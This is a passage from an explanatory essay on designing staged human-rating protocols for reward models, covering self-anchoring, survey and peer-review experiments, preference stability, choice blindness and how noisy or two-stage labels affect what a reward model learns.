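Groups A, C and D all begin with a judgment made without the fact-check. Comparing A's answers with the first answers from C and D shows whether people answer differently when they know that a second question is coming. If people in C and D don't know in advance and their first answers match A's, a designer can drop A and use those first answers instead.

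With 200 raters in each of groups B and D, the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. An 80% chance of detecting a real 12-point gap requires about 270 raters in each group.

Even a well-measured gap could have causes other than anchoring. Raters in B know the limit when they read X, so they easily notice the figure of twelve tablets. Raters in D have already read X and may not go back to it. If they miss the error for that reason, they aren't anchoring on their own first answer, and showing both model answers again next to the fact-check should help.

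A larger problem is that group B is not neutral when the reveal is a verdict. B is an advice-first group, and people who see a verdict first may rely on it too much. Suppose that raters who weighed the verdict correctly would prefer X 48% of the time. Then B's 40% is eight points too low because of over-reliance, and D's 52% is four points too high because of self-anchoring. Two thirds of the 12-point gap then comes from B, the group meant to be the standard. Someone who attributed the whole gap to self-anchoring would conclude that the staged protocol had failed, even though its final judgments were more accurate than B's.

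The leaflet extract makes B a better benchmark, because the rater has to apply it herself. If the rater sees a verdict instead, the designer can include items where the verdict is wrong and the right answer is known. If B matches the wrong verdicts more often than D does, part of the gap between B and D comes from over-reliance on the verdict in B.

The gap also combines two opposing effects, which can cancel out. Self-anchoring keeps raters in D close to their first answer, while a wish to please the researcher may lead them to change it. If B and D give the same result, staging hasn't shifted the average, but the designer can't conclude that neither effect was present.

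### A trial with conference reviewers

Peer review at computer science conferences is much like a staged protocol. Reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply, and can then change their scores, but they rarely do. At NeurIPS 2016, the score changed in only about 10% of reviews. Anchoring could explain this, as authors often complain, but so could weak replies.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of reviewer anchoring with 108 researchers, all of whom had a doctorate or were studying for one. Each reviewed the same short, made-up paper over a video call. The paper described a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping websites, and its main result appeared in an animated chart. The control group saw the chart working properly, with a quality score that rose from 2.21 to 2.63. The other group saw it frozen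 on its first frame, where the score reached only 2.23.

After a reviewer in the second group submitted her scores, the experimenter pretended to notice a technical fault and asked her to reload the page. After the reload, the chart worked and she could edit her review. In the four-group test, the control group corresponds to B and the other group to D.

| Average score | Frozen chart, before the correction | Frozen chart, after the correction | Control group |
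|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation, how well the evidence supports the conclusions (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring on either the evaluation score or the overall score. Reviewers who saw the chart late ended up matching the evaluation scores of those who had seen it from the start. On the overall score, they closed about three quarters of the gap, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

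The evaluation score is a much stronger test than the overall score. The frozen chart had clearly lowered the evaluation score, so a complete refusal to revise it would have been easy to detect. For the overall score, the variances the researchers report imply a margin of error of almost 0.6 points on the difference between the revised and control scores, while the initial gap was only about 0.5. Even if no reviewer had raised her overall score, the trial might well have failed to detect it. Both results are compatible with partial self-anchoring.

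Only 15 of the 54 reviewers in the second group changed their overall score, all upwards, and 28 changed no scores. Yet the group's average ended up close to the control group's. A low rate of revision, such as the 10% at NeurIPS, is therefore poor evidence of anchoring. Many reviewers may have thought the better result deserved the same score, and some told the researchers they couldn't judge how impressive either result was.

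The design removed some of the usual reasons to defend a first answer. The reviewers' initial scores had been right for the paper they saw, and a technical fault explained the change, so nobody had to admit a mistake. They also had no other reviewers to impress or authors to argue with. Liu and colleagues note that reviewers at a real conference might defend their scores more because others can see them. A rater who learns that she preferred the answer with a dangerous dose has more reason to defend her choice than these reviewers did, because changing it means admitting a mistake.

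The trial also had no re-ask control. The experimenter asked reviewers to edit their reviews in light of the new chart, which is a strong hint that the chart should matter. If some reviewers raised their scores to be helpful, this could have masked self-anchoring. But they also edited the form that held their first answers, which should have encouraged self-anchoring.

Among the 82 reviewers who were at least fairly confident, the revised and control averages were both 6.00. Among the 26 less confident reviewers, the revised average was 5.62 and the control average was 6.15. This goes against the idea that people hold most firmly to their first answer when they are sure of themselves. But with 13 less confident reviewers in each group, the difference could be noise, and the researchers treat it only as a lead for future work.

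### Asking survey questions twice

Political scientists have much larger samples. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a piece of information, others don't, and everyone then gives an opinion once. In a repeated-measures design, people also give their opinion beforehand. Researchers long avoided this design because they feared that people would stick to their first answers. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this in six studies and found that the two designs tended to give the same results, but that asking people twice made the results much more precise. They encouraged other researchers to use the repeated-measures design, and many did.

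Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the test on a far larger scale. They ran six experiments on three samples totaling 13,163 American adults, and randomly assigned people to answer each question once or twice. The questions asked for opinions about public policy, not model outputs, but some of the experiments included all four groups of the test above. One experiment used the fact that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget. Some people answered once, either without this fact (A) or with it (B). Others answered twice, and between their answers received either nothing new about the subject (C) or the fact (D).

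Three of the experiments gave people information between two identical questions. The table shows how much smaller the effect of the information was among people who had already given an opinion:

| Information | AmeriSpeak sample | Prolific sample | Lucid sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid is about 1% of the budget | 26% smaller | 39% smaller | 12% smaller |
| Which party favours importing prescription drugs | 56% smaller | 25% smaller | 30% smaller |
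| Arguments for or against genetically modified organisms | 20% smaller | 10% smaller | 14% smaller |

(AmeriSpeak recruits its members by random sampling, while people sign themselves up for the other two. The third experiment compares two opposing messages, so it has no group that heard nothing new.)

Most of these differences could individually be due to chance, but all nine are in the same direction. The other three experiments asked people two versions of a question, for instance about spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". Across all 18 tests, giving a first answer reduced the effect by 20% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, another version of the same study, also reports that effects consistently shrank.

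The surveys provide the best available estimate of self-anchoring, and it is modest. In the invented example, the fact-check moved opinion by 30 points between A and B and by 17 points between C and D. This is a 43% reduction, about twice the reduction found in the surveys.

The estimate fits with the earlier finding of no difference, because Clifford and colleagues had far fewer participants and a reduction of a fifth is hard to detect in a small study. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that the usual check can easily miss this kind of problem. They took the data from the welfare experiment, with about 450 people, and lowered the second answers by 0.20 points on a three-point scale for everyone who had seen the questions in one of the two orders. The standard test didn't detect this artificial influence of the first question on the second, even though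 it was about 70% as large as the effect of the wording itself.

Liu and Zhang also work out when such an influence does no harm. In the welfare experiment, half of the people see one wording first and half see the other. If the first question influences the second answer equally in both orders, the influence cancels out when a researcher combines all the answers. Otherwise, half of the difference between the two influences remains as an error. A staged protocol can't benefit from this, because a rater can't read the fact-check first and then judge X as though she hadn't.

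If people stick to their first answers to look consistent, more time between the two questions should help them forget those answers. Jordan and colleagues varied the number of other survey questions in between from none to about 20. Each extra question reduced the effect further, by a little over 1%, rather than restoring it, although the questions in between often belonged to other repeated-measures experiments, which may have affected how people answered. A designer therefore shouldn't expect to prevent self-anchoring by moving the follow-up to the end of a session.

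Many people had a poor idea of their first answers even within one survey. After the second question, Jordan and colleagues asked respondents whether their views had changed since the first. Of those whose answers had moved, half reported no change and another 11% thought they had moved in the opposite direction. The first answer reduced the effect of the information by 54% among people who correctly described whether and how their answers had changed, and by a negligible 2% among the rest.

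One would expect this if people need to remember an answer to stay consistent with it. But the researchers point out a flaw in the comparison. People swayed by the information were more likely to describe their change incorrectly, so the "correct" group contains too many people whom the information never affected. That would make the effect look smaller in this group even if memory played no role.

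Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most surveys because it roughly halved the standard error. An estimate that is 20% too small but twice as precise is often closer to the truth. With those figures, asking twice gives a smaller expected squared error if the true effect is less than about 4.3 times the standard error of the single-question design. A developer with thousands of raters will often be past that point, because the standard error is already small and the 20% shrinkage adds more error than the extra precision removes.

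### Pressure to change

Asking people for their opinion again can also move them away from their first answers. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, tested two competing hypotheses. Under the "opinion anchor" hypothesis, people who give their opinion repeatedly will change it less because they want to be consistent. Under the "opportunity to revise" hypothesis, they will change it more because the researcher gives them a chance to update it. Two survey experiments supported the second hypothesis.

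One of the 18 tests by Jordan and colleagues also went strongly in this direction. They asked people whether they would support a new clinic for opioid addiction a quarter of a mile from their home, and whether they would support one two miles away. In the Prolific sample, the effect of distance was 77% larger among people who answered both questions than between groups who answered only one. The other two samples showed little difference, so this may be a fluke. Or the second question may have made some people notice the distance and conclude that it ought to matter. A rater who sees the same question again after a fact-check can likewise conclude that the fact-check ought to matter.

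Compliance, which survey researchers call a demand effect, could account for some of these larger shifts. It may also explain why the misleading response swayed the Hanoi students more when they had already answered. In a four-group test, that pattern would appear as negative self-anchoring, with group D further from group A than group B is.

These results may differ from the 20% shrinkage because people received different information. Someone who reads a sentence about the foreign aid budget is free to keep her opinion. Giving her a full argument against her answer and then asking the same question again comes close to telling her that she was wrong. No study has varied both the kind of reveal and the number of questions, so this explanation is a guess.

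Dividing every shift by 0.8 would not reliably correct for self-anchoring, because the change in the effect ranged from 56% smaller to 77% larger across the 18 tests. It is better to ask, as Liu and Zhang suggest for repeated-measures surveys, how large the distortion would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the invented example, self-anchoring can't overturn the claim that the fact-check lowered support for X, because it can only have made the fall look too small. Compliance would have to account for all 17 points to overturn it. The claim that most informed raters still prefer X is much less secure, because support is at 52% and the claim fails if self-anchoring accounts for more than two points.

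When a decision depends on a margin like that, the designer has to measure the distortion for the specific task. If the first answers in C and D are used in place of group A, this measurement requires 270 raters in B and 270 in C, adding 810 judgments to a staged protocol that already has at least 270 raters.

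## Whether the preferences are stable and consistent

Even when final judgments are free of self-anchoring, they can be a poor guide to what raters want, because the same people might answer differently a week later or if the question were worded differently.

### Four properties of a set of ratings

A rater's judgments are stable if she gives the same answer to the same item at another time, and consistent if her answers fit together across equivalent wordings, orders and answer formats. Agreement means that different raters give the same answer. Judgments are valid if they measure what the designer wants to know, such as which answer would serve the person who asked about paracetamol. Any of these can hold while another fails:

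| Holds | Fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Consistency | A rater always picks the answer on the left. She repeats every choice while the answers stay in place, and reverses every choice when the designer swaps them. |
| Consistency | Stability | A rater prefers X today in every wording and order. Next week she is in a hurry and prefers the shorter Y, again in every wording and order. |
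| Agreement | Validity | A hundred raters choose X because it is warm and well organised, and none of them knows the safe limit. |
| Validity | Agreement | The designer wants to know which tone people like. One rater likes warm answers, another likes plain ones, and both report this correctly. |

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two model responses were, then scored some pairs again after a substantial delay with the responses in reverse order. The study reports high stability within raters, but agreement between them was limited. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality, which these raters did not score.

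Raters can give stable answers and still interpret a question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their answers perfectly, so asking again would not reveal the difference. A designer would have to ask raters what they think the word means.

### Changed and unchanged answers

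A rater's preference is stable if she gives the same answer to the same item when she has the same information. A rater who chooses X, reads the fact-check and then chooses Y has answered with different information, so the switch doesn't show that her preferences are unstable. She may have two stable preferences, one for X when she doesn't know the limit and one for Y when she knows that X exceeds it. To find out, the designer would have to ask both questions again, the first without the fact-check and the second with it.

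An unchanged answer is also weak evidence of a stable preference. The rater may remember her earlier choice, or she may be choosing at random, and with two options she would repeat herself half the time.

Behavioural scientists have two terms for answers without a settled preference behind them. A non-attitude is an answer someone gives only because the question demands one. Ghafouri's team trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on several political issues, people's answers at one time hardly predicted their answers at another. A constructed preference, as the psychologist Paul Slovic described in 1995, is one a person puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. It reflects something the person cares about, but it may change when something else catches their attention.

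Repeated answers alone do little to separate the two. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same response 68% of the time. Leaving ties aside, this is what would happen if every rater leaned towards one response in each pair and chose it on 80% of occasions:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

The same figure would result if 36% of the preferences were completely firm and the rest were coin tosses:

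0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68

A third session wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that raters would give the same answer all three times in 52% of cases. With four sessions, the predictions are still close, at 41% and 44%. A designer needs other evidence, such as how strong the preference was or whether the two responses differ in any way that someone could care about.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model only on "much better" judgments, because raters had repeated their slight preferences less often than their strong ones. This kept 291 of the 673 judgments that were not ties, and the evidence for discarding so many is weak. The repeat rates for strong and slight preferences differed by 15 points, with a margin of error of about 22 points. The true margin is probably wider, since all of the comparisons came from only ten people.

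### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies out of 100 during conversations. In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful a user's prompt was, so they weren't judging model outputs. Neither dataset used a staged rating protocol.

The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then matched prompts whose lists were similar. The similarity threshold was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a matched pair as inconsistent if the same rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

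| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same rater | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| The median rater's own share of such pairs | 56% | 37% |
| Average gap, in points | 23.7 | 16.3 |

A similarity threshold doesn't guarantee that two items deserve the same score. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, the rater scored two different replies to the same or nearly the same prompt, and preferring one of them isn't inconsistent.

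In an appendix, the researchers vary the threshold, and the result raises the same doubt. They count 43,933 similar PRISM pairs at the 0.9 threshold instead of 683, and don't explain the difference. Of these pairs, 55% are at least 15 points apart, and the share stays between 54% and 55% whether the threshold is 0.6 or 1. If the share measured how people treat equivalent items, it should fall as the items become more alike. Differences between the replies would explain why it doesn't.

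The better evidence is a set of 44 cases in which one rater scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted the cases by hand:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The reply to "Hello" |
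| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

These percentages don't describe raters in general, because the researchers chose the 44 pairs for their differing scores and don't report how many identical items received matching scores. The sample is also effectively smaller than 44, since the three scores for the greeting can form three of the pairs.

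The sorting is also partly circular. The researchers judged that greetings and thanks give nobody a plausible reason for a preference, then classified all 18 inconsistencies on such exchanges as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that the sorting was interpretive. The rater may instead have thought the greeting was fine every time, and given it 50 when she meant "nothing special" and 100 when she meant "nothing wrong", though this doesn't easily explain the 10. In that case her opinion would be stable and only her use of the scale would vary. For exchanges like this, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking only whether the reply is acceptable, which would remove the problem.

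### The same request in other words

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so these ratings can be used to study consistency but not stability. The similarity search found seven pairs of closely similar prompts. Ghafouri's team read them and judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, while in the other four one prompt was clearly worse.

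On the three equivalent pairs, raters' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On the four unequal pairs, 8% of comparisons reversed the expected order by more than 15 points. One rater gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a far more graphic version.

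By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs differed in the direction the researchers expected. The researchers count only 78 of the 673 comparisons (12%) as strongly inconsistent.

Even the pairs treated as equivalent may not be fully equivalent. Raters as a group saw a difference between the two reactor prompts, giving the first an average of 80 and the second 65. Li and colleagues created their prompts by asking a language model for 11 versions of each original, graded from benign to clearly harmful, and allowed up to two versions of the same original into the final set. Some of the matched prompts may therefore be versions that the model wrote to differ in harm. Gaps of more than 30 points were also much rarer for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5%) than for the reactor prompts (24%).

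Rewording the instructions, rather than the item, seems to matter less. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten experienced freelance raters worked through 650 items with paraphrased versions of the instructions given to AI judges. The study puts people's robustness to rewording at a kappa of 0.80, with a difference of 0.07. Kappa, like alpha, corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

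If two raters match on 80% of choices and would match on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The study also cites earlier work in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement between raters from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the raters had confirmed the task was the same. So a designer can't assume two wordings are interchangeable just because raters say they are.

### Filtering out inconsistent raters

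The most widely quotable claim from Ghafouri and colleagues is that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Since no rater saw a prompt twice, they needed a substitute for repeated items. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance in random sets of her scores of the same size

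A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores for child harm vary as much as her scores for a random mixture of prompts. The half of the raters with lower ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, and across raters the ratio correlated at −0.65 with the average harm score. The researchers conclude that inconsistent scoring errs towards leniency and doesn't simply cancel out.

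However, the ratio doesn't measure whether raters would repeat their scores. Suppose a theme contains five prompts of increasing harm. A strict rater scores them 95, 95, 100, 100 and 100, while a more discriminating rater scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The strict rater's variance is 6 and the discriminating rater's is 800, but the discriminating rater could give exactly the same scores next week. If both use the bottom of the scale for harmless prompts elsewhere, the strict rater gets a low ratio and the discriminating rater gets a high one. This could explain at least part of the link between inconsistency and leniency, and filtering on the ratio may remove people who make fine distinctions.

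The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce from the paper. In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most scored it above 50. Drawing only from the low-ratio half changed the majority label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the high-ratio half changed it for 11 prompts. Together that is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine both simulations. The researchers say it remains unknown whether filtering would improve a reward model.

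They also answer several objections to their view of rating data, including that careless raters explain all the inconsistencies. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that no demographic or psychological trait they tested predicts the inconsistency ratio well enough to screen for it. This doesn't fully rule out carelessness, since someone can pass an attention check and still skim an output such as a greeting.

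Another objection is that errors average out over many raters. The researchers cite the leniency pattern as evidence that they don't, but that evidence depends on the doubtful ratio. They have a better answer to the related suggestion that developers could build all these errors into a more elaborate statistical model. Each kind of error needs a different remedy. A developer should discard a non-attitude, ask a better question where people construct a preference, and repair the task where raters misunderstood it. Whatever the percentages are, the developer can't work out from a single noise term which remedy to use.

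The paper answers the objection that checks cost too much by pointing out that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating job would cost $250. It leaves open the objections that developers may come to rely less on human ratings and that these problems may be less common in other datasets.

### Raters who defend the wrong answer

If people construct preferences on the spot, they may not notice when someone attributes the opposite preference to them. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, people looked at photographs of two faces and chose the face they found more attractive. Most didn't notice when the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice.

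*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the experiment to model outputs. Fifty online raters each chose the better of two chatbot replies in 20 short conversations from Anthropic's public preference data. On half of the trials, raters then saw a new page with one reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. On four of these trials per person, the page showed the reply the rater had rejected. It didn't show the other reply or the letters A and B.

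Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, with a 95% confidence interval from 86% to 94%. In 39 of the 50 cases, a rater missed all four. Wu then traced what the written justifications referred to:

| Justification | Swaps |
|---|---|
| Stated that this was not the chosen reply | 18 (9%) |
| Described the reply that the rater had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Described the reply on the page | 42 (21%) |
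| Too vague to match either reply | 71 (35.5%) |

One rater chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed her the reply she had rejected, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. She praised that reply as specific and accurate.

The table shows a weaker effect than the 91% figure. Raters clearly adopted the wrong reply in about a fifth of the swaps, and in a third they kept defending their real choice without commenting on the page. Forty per cent of the participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine of them described it in the final questionnaire even though they hadn't objected to any swap. Some raters may have stayed silent out of politeness or because they wanted to finish a paid task quickly.

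The 91% figure measures how often people fail to correct a page that misreports their choice. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but don't object leave the same corrupted label as people who don't notice. But the software had recorded the real choice before the swap, and an ordinary rating task has no swap, so 91% isn't an error rate for labels.

The figure warrants caution because it comes from one small online sample, and its confidence interval treats the 200 swaps as independent although each person contributed four. Language models also did most of the coding of the justifications. The replies in a pair needed to differ by only about a tenth of their characters, so some may have been nearly interchangeable, and the raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Many of the choices were probably close calls, where a person can honestly find reasons for either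 reply. Raters may be much more likely to notice a swap when the reply they just rejected contains a serious error, such as a dangerous dose.

The experiment still matters for the design of a follow-up page that restates the rater's earlier choice. If a software error displays the wrong choice, it could go unreported for a long time, so the designer should set up an automatic check of the display against the stored choice. Showing both answers in full, with the same labels and positions as before, restores the cues that the experiment removed.

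Raters' explanations also deserve less trust than they usually get. When a rater explains why her initial and final judgments differ, she may be giving reasons she has only just thought of.

The words "You chose X" might also influence the final judgment. Wu cites experiments in which swapping people's choices of faces affected their later choices, and reversing their answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. This suggests a test of self-anchoring that the comparison of four groups can't provide. A researcher could show a small random group of raters initial judgments they hadn't made, collect their final judgments and explain the deception afterwards. If the final judgments moved towards the displayed answers, that would show that the display has an effect separate from the raters' actual initial judgments.

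### What unstable labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how many wrong labels it takes to degrade a reward model. He took about 160,000 choices from the same Anthropic data, reversed between 0% and 50% of them at random, and trained two kinds of model on the result. He measured the signal by the average gap between a model's scores for the preferred and the rejected reply. According to the curves he fitted, this gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed in the smaller model, DeBERTa, and 32.6% in the larger Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranks correctly, changed little. In DeBERTa it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

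Wu presents this as a hidden danger, since developers usually monitor accuracy. It is also roughly what the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. If raters prefer a to b with probability P and a share s of the labels is reversed at random, the data show a preference of

P × (1 − s) + (1 − P) × s

A two-point gap in scores corresponds to a probability of P = 0.88 that reply a is preferred. With 20% of labels reversed, a is preferred in 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.73 of the labels, which corresponds to a gap of one point. The gap halves, but a still scores higher, as it does for any reversal rate s below 50%. Given enough data, random reversals below that rate make a reward model less confident without changing which reply it scores higher.

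When Wu reversed only the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. That is a concern if raters are least stable on close calls. However, his test was harsher than indecision would be, because he reversed every close pair, and a rater with no preference would choose the "wrong" side only about half of the time.

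A retest result can't be compared directly with the 16.3% or 32.6% either. In the example where raters choose their usual favourite 80% of the time, 32% of repeated choices differ, but only 20% of individual labels depart from the favourite. Wu's reversals are also in addition to any instability already in the Anthropic data.

### Scores against choices

A rater's separate scores for two replies should also match her choice between them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 computer science students and 720 pairs of chatbot replies. Each student scored single replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a new order, chose between the same replies or declared no preference. Two students judged each pair. The researchers treated the reply with the higher score as the one preferred in the scoring task.

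| Comparison | Same preference | Same preference, or at least one tie |
|---|---|---|
| One student, scores against choices | 60% | 88% |
| Two students, both choosing | 59% | 81% |
| Two students, both scoring | 54% | 86% |

When a student judged the same replies in both formats, her two judgments matched about as often as those of two students using the same format. Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format, and she preferred opposite replies in only 12% of cases. Weighted kappa, which penalises opposite preferences more heavily than ties, was somewhat higher between a student's own judgments (0.50) than between those of two students (0.38 to 0.40).

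It isn't clear how much of the mismatch comes from the change of format, because the students never repeated a task in the same format and some of their answers would have changed anyway. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that students disagreed on mostly different pairs in the two formats, with a correlation of 0.2. They also found no evidence that choices are more reliable than scores, although supposed reliability is a common reason for preferring choices.

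In 1971 Lichtenstein and Slovic described people who chose one option and then gave the other a higher value. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal and colleagues reported frequent conflicts between scores and choices for model outputs. These conflicts are another reason to keep the same format before and after the reveal, since some raters who choose first and score later will appear to have changed their minds only because the format changed.

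### Drift within a session

A rater's judgment may also change gradually as she works. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters who work under stress or read distressing material for long periods will increasingly prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

They argue that a shift of this kind wouldn't average out. If strain affects a share f of the judgments and raises the preference for comforting replies by δ in each of them, the overall preference rises by f × δ, however many judgments the developer collects. To illustrate, if f = 20% and δ = 15 points, a pair that would otherwise split evenly splits 53 to 47. The paper's evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and it has no direct evidence from people who compare model outputs. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices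 stayed steady over a session after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions.

A rater's judgment can drift between the initial and final ratings in a staged protocol. Drift should be negligible over a minute, but not if the designer saves every follow-up question for the end of a two-hour session, when raters are tired. A re-ask control, which repeats the question after the same delay without revealing new information, would account for tiredness but not for any distress the new information causes, for instance by describing what happened to people who took bad advice.

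### Testing whether final judgments last

Showing that a staged protocol yields stable preferences requires retesting the same raters' final judgments after a delay, with the answers in reversed positions, and with an equivalent wording of the question. None of the staged studies discussed so far reports all three checks on its final judgments, and the two delayed retests described above did not include a reveal.

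For research purposes, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 20–30% of the items after one to two weeks. In a staged protocol, the returning raters need to see the fact-check again. Otherwise, a rater who goes back to her earlier preference may have forgotten what the fact-check said, and her answer wouldn't show what she prefers when she knows it. The designer could withhold the fact-check from a separate group to measure how quickly people forget.

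Testing whether a rater's preferences are consistent across wordings requires questions that mean the same thing. "Which answer would be better for the person who asked?" and "Which answer would help this person more?" are close enough to test. "Which answer is safer?" is a different question, so a rater who answers it differently isn't being inconsistent.

It is best to change one thing at a time. Suppose that 600 raters return after two weeks and the designer divides them at random into three equal groups, all of which see the fact-check. The figures are invented:

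| What changed at the retest | Same choice as the final judgment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% |
| X and Y swapped positions | 83% |
| The question had a new wording | 74% |

15% of the choices changed even though the task stayed the same. The new wording changed about another 11%, with a margin of error of about eight points. The two-point difference for position could easily be due to chance.

The 85% also needs a comparison group that judges X and Y without the fact-check both times. If that group also repeats 85% of its choices, the fact-check may have changed what people prefer, but it hasn't made their preferences more stable.

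The overall repeat rate can also be high when most raters agree but the minority's answers are unstable. Suppose that 180 of the 200 raters in the first group had chosen Y after reading the fact-check and 20 had chosen X. If 165 of the 180 choose Y again and five of the 20 choose X again, the overall rate is still 85%, but the rate is 92% for Y and 25% for X. Most of the raters who stayed with X after the fact-check therefore had no lasting preference for it.

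## Which of the two answers should count

A developer who runs a staged protocol gets two judgments of every item and has to decide which to train the reward model on. Suppose again that 60 of 100 raters prefer X, the warm answer with the wrong paracetamol limit, before reading a fact-check, and 25 prefer it afterwards. Thirty-eight raters switched from X to Y, and three switched from Y to X.

### Four sets of labels from the same raters

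The developer can train on the initial judgments, on the final ones, on both, or only on answers that stayed the same. The last column uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn each share into the gap in scores that a reward model would learn from it:

| Labels used | Number of labels | Share for X | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial judgments | 100 | 60% | X ahead by 0.4 |
| Final judgments | 100 | 25% | Y ahead by 1.1 |
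| Both, equally weighted | 200 | 42.5% | Y ahead by 0.3 |
| Unchanged answers only | 59 | 37% | Y ahead by 0.5 |

When the developer counts both judgments equally, the two votes of a rater who switched cancel out. With unequal weights, X stays ahead as long as the final judgments carry less than two sevenths of the total weight, or about 29%.

Keeping only unchanged answers removes everyone who changed their mind because of the fact-check, along with many people who answer at random. Suppose a more persuasive version of X wins all 100 initial votes, and 80 raters abandon it once they know the limit. The unchanged answers are then 20 votes for X and none for Y, so the reward model learns to score X far above Y, although four in five informed raters reject X. Even the milder filter that Ghafouri and colleagues tried, which removed inconsistent raters, changed the majority label on some prompts.

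Using both judgments has a less obvious problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. A fact-check that only the raters see fits this definition. They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. (The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to come up.)

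This can produce odd results. Add a third answer, Z, which gives the same wrong limit as X in clumsier wording. Suppose every rater ranks the answers X, Z, Y before the fact-check and Y, X, Z after it, and the developer gives the final judgments 60% of the weight:

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Y | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
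| Z | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores X highest because X wins every comparison with Z, even though Y wins 60% of its comparisons with X. Y scores highest only if the final judgments carry more than two thirds of the weight.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that estimate a range of possible scores for each answer, where a wide range indicates that the labels conflict. The designer of a staged protocol knows which judgment came first, and could train one reward model on the initial judgments and another on the final ones. Answers that score much higher on the first model probably appeal mainly to people who don't know the facts.

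### The argument for the informed answer

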